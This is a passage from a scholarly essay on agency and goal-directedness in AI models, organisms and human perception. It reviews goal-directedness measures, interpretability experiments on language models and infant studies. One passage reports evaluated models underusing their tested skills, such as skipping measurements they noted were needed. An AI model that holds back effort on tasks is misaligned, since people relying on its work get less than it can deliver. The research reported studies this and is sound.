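0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits
```

A system that always took the rewarded action would score 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two actions. In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19 using natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits.

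The zero reward is no longer a problem, because if every action earns nothing, the formula predicts random behaviour whatever β is, and every policy scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. For example, an accurate weather forecaster isn't goal-directed towards sunshine.

Now compare a system that takes the rewarded action 90% of the time, whichever side it is on, with one that always goes left.

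| How often the reward is on the left | Always goes left | Takes the rewarded side 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.53 |
| 90% of situations | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50% of situations | 0 | 0.53 |
| 10% of situations | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Never | 1 | 0.53 |

If the reward is always on the left, the system that ignores it gets the higher score. If the reward is on the right in half of the situations, that system's score falls to 0, because the reward's location no longer helps us predict what the system does. Predicting the rewarded side with 90% confidence would then score about −0.74, which is worse than chance, so the best choice of β is 0.

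The last two rows look odd because the system that always goes left scores above zero even though it seldom or never gets the reward there. This happens because β can be negative, and a system that reliably avoids a payoff is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests, as an option, making the score negative when a system does worse than chance. This change is important if the measure is used for the goal condition, because a norm has to distinguish success from failure.

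### Which outcomes to measure

The problem of a goal that fits too closely returns if U can depend on the actions themselves, because every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this by defining goals over other things, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, it says that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. In the file case, we should measure goal-directedness towards what happens to the file or the server.

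We can also miss a goal by measuring the wrong outcome. If the assistant is working to keep the server reachable and we record only the number of 8s in its settings, it may look aimless. A low score means only that the variables we chose provide little evidence of a goal.

The difficulty of the goal also matters. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* reports an experiment on a grid where wind sometimes blows the system towards a cliff. When the goal area grew from one square to four, the score of an optimal policy for reaching it fell. More policies could now reach the goal, so success was weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. The score stayed high when the experimenters instead searched for the goal that best fitted the system's behaviour. The system always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better.

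The measure can't always distinguish ends from means either. If a system can affect its final goal only through an intermediate outcome, it must score at least as high for that outcome as for the goal. For example, a mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain square will score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. To find out which one it wants, an experimenter has to break the link between the square and the cheese, as Kenton and colleagues do.

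### Why the situations have to vary

A system that always goes left looks perfectly goal-directed as long as the reward is on the left. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analyse this problem mathematically in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), noting that even perfect information about optimal behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward. They show that if a system's choices are partly random in a certain regular way, an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments whose actions have sufficiently different effects. Behaviour under two different discount rates, which set how much less later rewards count, can also be enough.

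The coding assistant could be tested on a server whose start-up script overrides the port in the settings file, so that changing the file to 9090 leaves the server on 8080. If the assistant can notice this but stops after editing the file, its behaviour fits the goal of changing the text. If it goes on to find and change the script, its behaviour fits the goal of changing the port. We would need many such cases, because the result of a single one might be an accident or a memorised trick. It would also help to include servers where the script overrides nothing, to detect an assistant that always edits both places, which it could do without having a goal.

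Testing more situations narrows down the possible goals but never leaves exactly one. The assistant may want the server to use the requested port, or it may want the programmer to stop complaining. Both goals predict the same behaviour in every test where the programmer finds out what happened. A tester could add cases in which she never finds out, but other goals will always fit the results so far. The same is true of people, and we attribute goals to them by preferring simple goals that keep predicting their behaviour well.

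A score also describes a system's behaviour only in the situations it meets. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. It suggests that researchers may one day be able to identify a network's goals by working out the algorithm it has learned, which could be more reliable when circumstances change. However, it describes that research as at an early stage and considers behavioural methods more practical for now.

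### Goals that belong to the system

Someone could accept all of these scores and still deny that a network has goals of its own. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but it's the people in the room who want it warm. On this view, behaviour can show what a system is directed at, but the goal belongs to the system only if it comes from the system's own effort to keep existing.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) develop a theory of this kind in *A Matter of Time*. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but that the norms involved have different origins. A user or designer gives the thermostat its purpose, whereas a part of a cell has a function because it helps to maintain the cell, which in turn maintains the part. They define goal-directedness as maintenance that favours the system's continued viability. For agency, they also require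 the system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They argue that if we called something an agent whenever an observer could identify a state it prefers, we could no longer distinguish norms that a system generates from functions that somebody imposes on it.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) apply a similar idea to current AI. They draw on enactivism, which holds that thinking and acting arise from a living body's interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium continually adjusts its course to survive, whereas they argue that AI systems optimise objectives that people specified in advance. They conclude that the goals of these systems are "more apparent than real", but leave open that future artificial systems might have basic agency without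 being conscious.

Natural selection fixed a bacterium's goals at least as firmly as training fixes a network's, so the contrast between the two is weaker than it looks. According to Bennett, Dennett held that a machine has desires only because of what its owners want it for, and that animals have them only because of what evolution selected their features for. If a goal that comes from outside is not a system's own, then animals have no goals of their own either.

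Bennett rejected the claim about evolution. People attributed thoughts and wants to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of natural selection. In his view, how an animal does and would behave in various environments matters, and its origin is irrelevant. This helps answer the objection that people programmed the network, but it is less useful against López-Díaz and Gershenson, who are concerned with how a system maintains itself now.

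A more general objection is that their approach builds life into the definition of goals, since living things are the only clear examples of systems that make and repair their own parts. If having goals means pursuing one's own continued existence in this way, no present network has goals, but this follows from the definition and not from anything the networks did. Two assistants could find the same overriding script for the same reasons, yet if only one ran on hardware that repaired itself, only that one could have goals under this definition.

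The definition also has trouble with some goals of living things. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and then dies, and a hunger striker acts against her body's needs for a cause. Both clearly have goals. One could answer that the hunger striker is maintaining something other than her body, such as a commitment or a way of life. Barandiaran and colleagues leave room for this answer, since they allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits might sustain themselves. But then we would also have to ask whether a pattern in an assistant's behaviour could sustain itself, for example through notes that lead the assistant to act in ways that preserve them.

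López-Díaz and Gershenson criticise theories that treat agency as a basic property of life, because such theories do not explain how it could emerge from simpler matter. They also say that internal purpose alone does not separate every organism from every possible machine. They require a certain kind of organisation for agency, and they want experiments to determine which systems have it. A machine that rebuilt the parts it depended on might therefore count as an agent, even if nobody would call it alive.

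The self-maintenance view is harder to apply to a system that persists because it is useful. A company keeps running an assistant that edits files well and withdraws one that doesn't, so good edits help the assistant continue. Defenders of the view can answer that the company does the maintaining. A pet dog also depends on an owner to feed it, but the dog's own cells turn the food into tissue. No process in the assistant uses electricity to maintain the system's own parts in this way.

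Whether the goal is the assistant's own may matter for whether anything can be good or bad for the assistant. It matters much less to a programmer who wants to know what the assistant will do when the start-up script overrides her settings file. In either case, she can find out by testing it on servers with different set-ups.

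## What tests of trained networks show

A programmer can learn a lot by watching which files an assistant changes, but not what inside the assistant led to the change. Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to read and alter them. To read them, they usually train a probe, a small separate program that guesses some fact from the activations, such as where a piece stands on a board. If the probe guesses well, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In stronger experiments, researchers therefore change the activations, or the text the model has written so far, and check whether the output changes.

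### Beliefs and moves in a maze

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze drawn in text characters. The model had to pick up a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal square. At each step it received the current grid, wrote out some reasoning and output one of four moves. The harness, a very simple program, made the move and sent back the new grid, without any record of earlier moves.

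They used probes to estimate from the activations where the model was and whether it had the key, and called this estimate its belief. They then used its moves to infer how much it valued each square. The belief-action gap is the value the model lost by not making the best single move, given that belief and those values. Uncertainty causes a further loss because the best single move may still be wrong if the belief is spread over several squares. The table gives averages over 3,194 decisions. For the "before" column, the researchers made the model choose a move without reasoning.

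| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, even though the beliefs become less precise. This is relevant to the goal condition, because a system that pursues a goal should take the actions it represents as leading to that goal.

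But the loss of precision alone could explain some of the change. Suppose the model is on square A or square B. On A, going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 0, and on B the values are reversed. The model goes right. If the probe gives A a probability of 90%, the expected value is 1.8 for going left and 0.2 for going right, a gap of 1.6. If the probe gives A only 60%, the values are 1.2 and 0.8, a gap of 0.4. The loss from uncertainty rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the total falls from 1.8 to 1.2. These changes are in the same directions as the real results, even though the model in this example made the same move both times.

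The inferred values are also rough. On squares that the researchers had not used to fit them, the values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2% before it. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

The other experiments in the paper concern the source condition. The researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. The average probability it gave to the move it eventually made was 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed about six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In the decisions where the model clearly stated a choice in its text, its preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

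When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with part of the reasoning from another decision, its move followed the transplanted text. The edits they tried on its activations had much less effect. So the move depends on the text the model produces between the prompt and the answer. This fits the idea that an actor would have to include that text, which connects one forward pass to the next. But a simpler explanation is that the model continues whatever text it receives. If the text describes a route upwards, "up" is a likely continuation, whether or not anything has decided to go up.

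Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had already tested the same model in similar mazes. They used probes to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's activations. The map was blurred but showed roughly where the model and the goal were. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the reconstructed map. Many errors might therefore come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these moves probably fit the map by luck, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in a maze with few walls.

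They also edited the activations to move the model or the goal to another square. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they edited every layer at once, either where the grid appeared in the input or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't establish that the map the probes found guides the moves.

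### Steering an answer from inside

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (February 2026) had more success changing outputs by altering activations in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They tested two open models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma-3-27B, on two tasks. One task combines a factual question with a false hint. For example, the prompt states that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked. The right answer is Paris. The other task asks which of two people or things a pronoun refers to.

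They counted a concept as a belief if they could decode it from the model's activations while it reasoned. The more often they decoded "London" compared with "Paris", the more likely the model was to answer "London". They then had the model reason again while they added activations that encoded the answer it had not given. This shifted the balance between the two answers as intended in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, task and direction, compared with 50% expected by chance.

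The experiment bears on the source condition and on Davidson's view that beliefs must cause an action in the right way. It is good evidence that these internal states influence the answer. The influence may be slight, though, because an edit counted as a success if it shifted the probabilities at all, for example by lowering "Paris" from 99% to 98%.

It is also unclear whether the states are beliefs. Adding activations for "London" might make the word "London" more likely, as a hint would, without changing anything like a belief about where Auriol worked. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues addressed a similar worry about their prompts and found that mentioning the wrong answer in a neutral sentence affected the activations much less than asserting it. But that comparison varied the text the model reads, whereas the steering experiment adds activations directly.

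They also tested self-monitoring, which they define as a model's ability to report the state of its own activations. They showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly one of the answers had appeared in its activations. They then asked the model to label new questions, without explaining what the labels meant. Average accuracy ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Llama's scores on pronouns were the lowest overall, and its best scores were on factual questions.

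A model might do this by noticing which questions look alike. To check, the researchers added activations for the wrong answer while leaving the text unchanged. On factual questions, Gemma then labelled that answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%. In Llama, the same edit had no effect on the pronoun task. The Gemma result is evidence that the reports depend partly on internal states. It doesn't show that the model uses such monitoring to correct its beliefs, which the researchers say remains unclear.

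### Planning a rhyme

The two lines of a rhyming couplet must end in words that rhyme. If a model already represents a rhyming word when it starts the second line, it represents an outcome several words before producing it. This is relevant to the goal condition, though only for a very short-lived goal.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for such representations in three families of open models, with up to 70 billion weights. One of the opening lines they used was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which a second line could rhyme with by ending in "night". In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyming word fairly well from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In ordinary text, however, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each word is.

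Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a first line that called for another rhyme. In the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, at the most effective layer, 63% of the second lines ended in the new rhyme. They tested only five pairs of first lines, so the 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. The replacement had almost no effect in all the other models, which changed their rhyme only when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line.

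The probes therefore found information at the line break that most of the models did not use. A model can rhyme without planning by looking back at the earlier line when it reaches the end of the new one. Even in Gemma, the information that moves to the line break may be only the sound to match, not a chosen word. Five small components that copy information from the last word to the line break accounted for about 90% of the effect.

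According to Ma and Rui, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence in 2025 of a similar move to the line break in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. That study used transcoders, additional networks that researchers train to break a model's computation into parts they can interpret. Ma and Rui chose simpler methods because training transcoders takes a lot of computing power.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) proposes a stricter test. It notes that a probe could predict far ahead in a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but counting in twos requires no planning. Under its test, a model plans only if its representation of a later word also causes it to write words that prepare for that word. Ma and Rui measured how often the line ended in the new rhyme, which does not show whether the earlier words prepared for that ending.

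A network trained to play a game in which it pushes boxes to targets also shows evidence of planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers used a probe to decode the network's intended routes from its internal state after four moves. When they altered that state, the network planned and followed a longer route than necessary. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, since the edit changed both the decoded plan and the behaviour. However, the probe may be detecting a tendency to move a certain way on each square, which could produce the same route without the network comparing it with another.

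### Whether models use what they can do

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* depends on how well a goal predicts behaviour, so it doesn't separate these cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by first testing each skill on its own. A model scores 0 if it does no better than random choices and 1 if it does as well as its separately tested skills would allow.

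One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements would reduce it to 0.2 centimetres.

All eight models took fewer measurements per block when they had to build something than when they only had to find a block's height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Neither was perfect at planning and building two equal towers, but both scored very highly on that task, which means that by this measure they used nearly all of their ability.

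The ranking of the models was similar across tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and does not depend entirely on the task. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did somewhat better but still fell short of what its skills allowed.

A low score does not show that a model has no goal. Developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish quickly, and that aim would compete with careful measurement. Everitt and colleagues make this point and compare the tendency to the way people save energy. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models would do.

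Arghal and colleagues tested competing aims more directly. When a locked door blocked the way, gpt-oss-20b collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67.3% of the time. They suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrides the goal in the prompt.

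The fall from 100% to 17% is also relevant to adaptation. Kenton and colleagues would ask whether the model collects keys because of what keys do, and it does collect them far less often when they have no use. But a fixed rule of going to the key first whenever the grid contains a door could produce the same result. A better test would keep the key and the door but change what the key does, for example by making it lock doors, and let the model discover this from the results of its moves. The model in the maze experiments could not have learned this way because it had no record of its earlier moves.

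### Acting in the minimal sense

If agency only requires an actor to act on an environment, the clearest evidence is a change outside the computer. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* describes Coscientist, a system built around a language model that Boiko and colleagues presented in 2023. After a person asked for a chemical reaction, the system searched the web for suitable conditions and later produced the reaction in a real laboratory. The model itself only wrote text containing commands, which other programs and machines carried out.

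This satisfies the minimal definition if the whole system is the actor. It does not show who set the goal or whether the system would have changed its approach if the equipment had worked differently.

### Agency as a profile

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, do not look for one decisive property. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to some degree:

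1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do
2. having goals and using its resources to pursue them
3. assigning expected values to possible behaviours
4. selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis
5. planning over time and monitoring itself
6. learning from differences between what it expected and what happened
7. doing all of this more or less without outside control

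A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a low agency profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and turns itself on when there is dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as its limits are kept in mind. A grain of sand in a current is not an agent, even if it moves in the same pattern as the larva. They note that people do not usually call image classifiers agents, because classifiers only predict and categorise. Early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts, whereas later systems look for information, use tools and make their own plans. People still set most of the final goals, while the systems choose the steps.

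The experiments on language models provide some evidence for the first five capacities, but very little about learning during use. Chai and Railton report that most modern AI agents have components for memory and continual adaptation, but having these components doesn't show how well a system adapts when the effects of its actions change.

A profile makes systems easier to compare, but it doesn't settle how much of each capacity is enough. Chai and Railton grant even a nerve cell and a motion-sensitive light switch the most basic dimension of agency, though they add that we don't think of either as having much of it. They also use "system" loosely, so the profile doesn't help us decide whether to assess the weights, a conversation or the model with its harness.

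### A threshold that depends on history

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* argues that we do need a threshold, because we treat agents differently from things that only resemble them. We rely on machines, but we may trust an agent to look after something when nobody is watching. In this account, three things must influence what an agent does: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the range of things it can do, and its environment. Its actions must in turn change all three. An agent must also be able to develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack other things.

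By this standard, the language models of 2024 were not agents, because developers prepared them for particular tasks and prescribed what they should learn. The paper makes a partial exception for the characters in a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. ChatGPT controlled the characters, and a record of each one's experiences influenced its later plans. According to the paper, they fit the definition inside the simulation, but the design would probably not work as well in the real world, since the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memories or invented events. Park and colleagues did not claim that their characters had genuine agency.

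The paper gives single-celled organisms as an example of systems that regulate themselves but lack this kind of individuality, because their reactions seem to depend on their species and not on what each one has learned. A bacterium would therefore fail this test, although Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as the model case of an agent. A simulated character would fail their test because it does nothing to maintain itself. More experiments on bacteria or language models could not settle this disagreement over whether agency requires an individual history or self-maintenance.

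### The 2024 verdict and systems with memory and tools

Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions from 2009 to ChatGPT. They found that it fails the boundary and goal conditions and partly fails the source condition. They call it an automaton for conversation, or a "library-that-talks". They say it carries out operations that people define from outside, whereas an agent defines its own actions.

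They already knew of systems with added memory, planning and tools, and compared a model without these additions to the hero of the film *Memento*. He cannot form new memories, so he leaves himself notes and photographs in order to act. Added memory, planning and tools are now common, so each reason they gave is worth checking.

A model with a harness still does not produce or sustain itself, so one of their reasons for saying it fails the boundary condition still applies. Their other reason is that a language model's own activity does not directly affect it. That is true of fixed weights, but not of a system that stores notes. For example, if an assistant records on Monday that a start-up script overrides the settings file, that note can change what it does on Tuesday.

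On the goal condition, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that nothing in the model runs down if it fails to act, and that its goals come from outside. Notes and tools don't change the first point, and Chai and Railton's description of current systems largely supports the second. They also say that ChatGPT never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. That claim is weaker now, because a harness can return an error message without anyone asking, and gpt-oss-20b often changed its preferred move while reasoning about the maze. But it may have changed its preference without recognising an error, and some of the changes were for the worse.

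The answer has changed most for the source condition. They thought the model was passive because it has no internal state and only responds to prompts, but allowed that it could partly overcome this by feeding its output back to itself, particularly within a well-designed larger system. An assistant that writes notes, starts searches and acts on the results is more clearly the source of what it does than the chatbot they described.

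They also doubted that such systems would work well, because small errors accumulate when nobody corrects them. If each step is right 98% of the time and any error ruins the task, a 50-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time. But they treated performance as an open empirical question and based their verdict mainly on self-maintenance instead. Better memory and tools would therefore not overturn the verdict, and someone who rejects self-maintenance as a requirement has little reason to accept it.

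The table compares four kinds of system. "Measured" means an experiment on at least one such system supports the entry, and "argued" means the entry depends on reasoning from how the system works or from a definition. The maze and block experiments count as tests of a model with a harness, because a program carried out the model's moves and returned the results.

| System | Boundary | Source | Goal | Adaptation |
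|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Argued: an observer can draw one, but the network does not maintain it | Argued: no, since it only categorises what it receives | Argued: none beyond the target people set in training | Argued: none with fixed weights |
| Game-playing policy | Argued: the same | Measured: editing its internal state changes the route it takes | Measured: it forms and follows routes for boxes. Argued: the aim came from training | Argued: none with fixed weights, but possible if training continues |
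| Chat model | Argued: the same, with several candidates for the actor | Measured: editing activations shifts its answers. Argued: it mostly reacts to prompts | Measured: one open model used rhyme information stored at the line break. Argued: it has no norms of its own | Argued: possible if the conversation contains the results of its actions |
| Model with harness | Argued: an observer can include the records and tools, but people maintain them | Measured: transplanted reasoning changes its moves. Argued: notes and tools make it less passive | Measured: it reaches set goals, but may underuse its skills or pursue a useless key. Argued: the final goals mostly come from people | Measured: it collects a key less often when there is no door, which a fixed rule could explain. Argued: it can adapt if it receives the results of its actions |

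## How people recognise agents

Researchers who probe a network's activations can compare their findings with a definition of agency, but in everyday life people take something for an agent as soon as they see it move or reply, without using one. According to the argument from circularity, this kind of recognition is the only test anyone has, so it matters what prompts it and how often it is wrong.

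### A film of moving shapes

Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) used a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. To make the film, Heider and Simmel cut the shapes out of cardboard, moved them a short distance at a time on a glass plate and photographed each position.

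They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as animate beings, usually people but in two cases birds. Of all the viewers, 19 told a connected story. In a typical version, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room and then escapes with one of them.

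Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 people, to treat the shapes as persons. This group's answers therefore show how far viewers agree, not whether people see persons spontaneously. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought that the disc entered the house for protection or out of fear. They agreed much less about why the triangles fought. Eighteen said that two men were fighting over a woman, 11 said that the large triangle was simply a bully, and seven gave various other reasons. By these counts, two viewers picked at random would have given the same kind of reason about a third of the time.

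A third group watched the film backwards, and their stories varied more. One viewer saw a man struggling with Fate, another a prisoner and his executioner, and another two parents arguing over a child.

Heider and Simmel explained many of the answers by where viewers thought a movement originated. If the large triangle moves up to the small one and stops, and the small one then moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. In reverse, they see the small triangle hit the large one. When a shape and the door move together, nothing in that movement shows which one is moving the other, yet every viewer thought that the shape moved the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the fact that the shapes also move alone in the film, whereas the door never does. They expected viewers to see the door push the triangle if the door had moved alone and the triangle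 had not, but they did not make that film.

Context also affects whether viewers see chasing or leading. In one scene, the large triangle follows the other two shapes around the house. Nearly everyone who saw the film forwards said that it was chasing them, since it had already won a fight against one of them. In the reversed film, the large triangle is in front. Only nine viewers of that version clearly identified which shapes were causing the movement. Four saw the small triangle and the disc chasing the large triangle, and five saw the large triangle leading them.

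Heider and Simmel did not set out to test whether viewers were correct. In one sense nearly all of them were wrong, because a cardboard triangle is not a bully. But people had planned the scenes and moved the shapes, so there were actors behind the movements, though not on the screen. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many researchers have continued to use the original film, so many later findings depend on the same few movements.

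### A circle that jumps over a barrier

Adults might describe shapes as people because they have seen cartoons, so psychologists have also tested infants. They repeat a scene until an infant loses interest, then change something and measure how long the infant looks. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method with 12-month-olds. In the simplified account given in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (Premack and Premack, 1997), one group watched a small circle jump over a barrier and touch a large circle. A control group saw the same jump with no barrier. Both groups then saw two scenes without a barrier. In one, the small circle went straight to the large one, and in the other it jumped as before.

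The infants who had seen the barrier looked longer at the jump, although the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. The control group looked equally long at both. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the first group had identified the circle's goal and expected it to take a rational route there. Similar experiments have given the same result with infants aged 6 to 12 months, according to a review by Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016).

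Premack and Premack accepted that the infants attributed a goal to the circle, but not that they attributed rationality or beliefs to it. Anything that pursues a target must be able to change its route when circumstances change, and they regarded this ability as motor competence. They also objected that infants who saw goals only in rational things could never see anything as both irrational and goal-directed. No theory predicted which paths would make an infant attribute a goal, so they asked what an infant would make of a ball that jumped higher than necessary or did two flips on the way over.

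*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) distinguishes two ways to explain why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a mental state. The paper argues that infants begin with explanations of the first kind and later extend them to the second. If that is right, an observer can see that something is directed at a goal without taking it to have a mind. Similarly, a programmer could say that her AI assistant edited the file to change the port without supposing that it wanted anything.

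### How the cues could be computed

The experiments suggest that people recognise agents by at least three cues: motion that starts by itself, responses to others, and efficient pursuit of a goal. A computer could calculate a simple version of each, although the brain may well do something different.

To measure self-started motion, a program could track every object and count the changes in its speed or direction that gravity, friction or contact with another object could not explain. In Heider and Simmel's film, the triangles would have many unexplained changes and the door would have none.

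For responses to others, the program could compare how often an object does something after a signal with how often it does so anyway:

```
contingency = P(response | signal) − P(response | no signal)
```

An object's responsiveness can be scored by subtracting how often it beeps during silence from how often it beeps after a question. If it beeps after 18 out of 20 questions and during 3 out of 20 silent periods of the same length, its score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. In *The role of agent behavior in infants' attribution of goals*, Johnson, Shimizu and Ok found that 12-month-olds treated an unfamiliar object's actions as goal-directed if they had seen it respond to a person in this way, but not if the person had treated the object as an agent and the object had taken no part. So the infants were not simply copying an adult's opinion of the object.

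Efficiency requires a candidate goal and a list of obstacles. For movement, a simple score is

```
efficiency = shortest available path / path taken
```

Suppose the two circles are 8 centimetres apart, with a thin barrier 3 centimetres high halfway between them. The shortest path over the barrier is 2 × √(4² + 3²) = 10 centimetres. A jump along that path scores 1 while the barrier is there. Once the barrier is gone, the same jump scores 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, because the straight path is now the shortest. Infants who expected the score to stay at 1 would be surprised to see the same jump after the barrier was removed. The control group had seen jumps that scored 0.8 from the beginning, so they had no reason to expect a higher score.

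*Beyond Rational Imitation* explains that an observer who assumes actions are rational can infer the goal, the action or the constraints from the other two. For example, someone who sees a circle jump on its way to a larger circle, but cannot see what lies between them, can infer that there is an obstacle.

Psychologists disagree about whether infants must classify something as a person or a self-moving agent before they attribute a goal to it. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999) reports three experiments on whether self-started motion is necessary. It concludes that infants begin with a principle that they apply to anything whose behaviour it can explain, rather than with a list of cues. *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) also finds that infants do not at first restrict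 goals to things that move by themselves, but adds that they soon come to expect self-started motion from things with goals.

### Errors in both directions

Each cue includes some things that most people would not count as agents and leaves out some that they would.

| Cue | What it wrongly includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-started motion | A wind-up toy after someone has let go of it | A person standing still |
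| Responses to others | A recorded message that plays when someone walks past | A person too absorbed in a book to answer |
| Efficient means to an end | A stone that falls straight to the ground | A dancer who crosses the stage in circles |

Infants make both kinds of error. Biro and colleagues describe an experiment by Luo and Baillargeon in which infants of five and a half months interpreted a self-propelled box's action as goal-directed. They also describe experiments in which Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand grasping one of two toys and then swapped the toys. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy, which suggests they had expected it to follow the first toy. When the hand wore a glove, they did not look longer at that event, even though a person was still reaching for a toy.

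Equal looking times are weaker evidence than a difference, because the infants might have attributed a goal without showing it in how long they looked. The result also depends on what the hand does. Six-month-olds did not seem to see a goal in another unfamiliar action, in which the back of a hand dropped onto a toy, but infants of the same age did when the hand also moved the toy to a new place.

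Dance is a difficult case for the efficiency cue in adults too. Schachner and Carey (2013) explain that observers should treat inefficient movement as evidence against a goal, yet people all over the world regularly watch dance and ritual. The movements themselves could be the dancer's goal, but a goal of that kind fits any path, even a rolling rock's.

An observer can avoid some errors in recognising agents by changing the circumstances. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. Both move straight towards what attracts them if nothing is in the way. If someone puts a card between the filings and the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. An observer can see this difference only when there is an obstacle, because the filings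 also appear to move by themselves along an efficient path.

We can call these responses errors because we know more than how the scene looked, such as who moved the cardboard or whose hand was in the glove. This knowledge is relevant to whether attributing agency is circular.

### Whether there is an agency detection device

The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that finds agents on very little evidence. He used it to help explain why people believe in gods and spirits. The usual evolutionary argument is that it was safer for our ancestors to mistake the wind for a predator than to miss a real one.

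Suppose a predator causes 2 out of every 100 rustles in the grass. Running away takes 1 unit of effort, and ignoring a predator does harm equal to 500 units. Over 100 rustles, someone who always runs loses 100 units, and someone who never runs loses 1,000. Always running is the better policy, even though it is a mistake 98 times out of 100. A habit of seeing agents could therefore be useful and still usually wrong.

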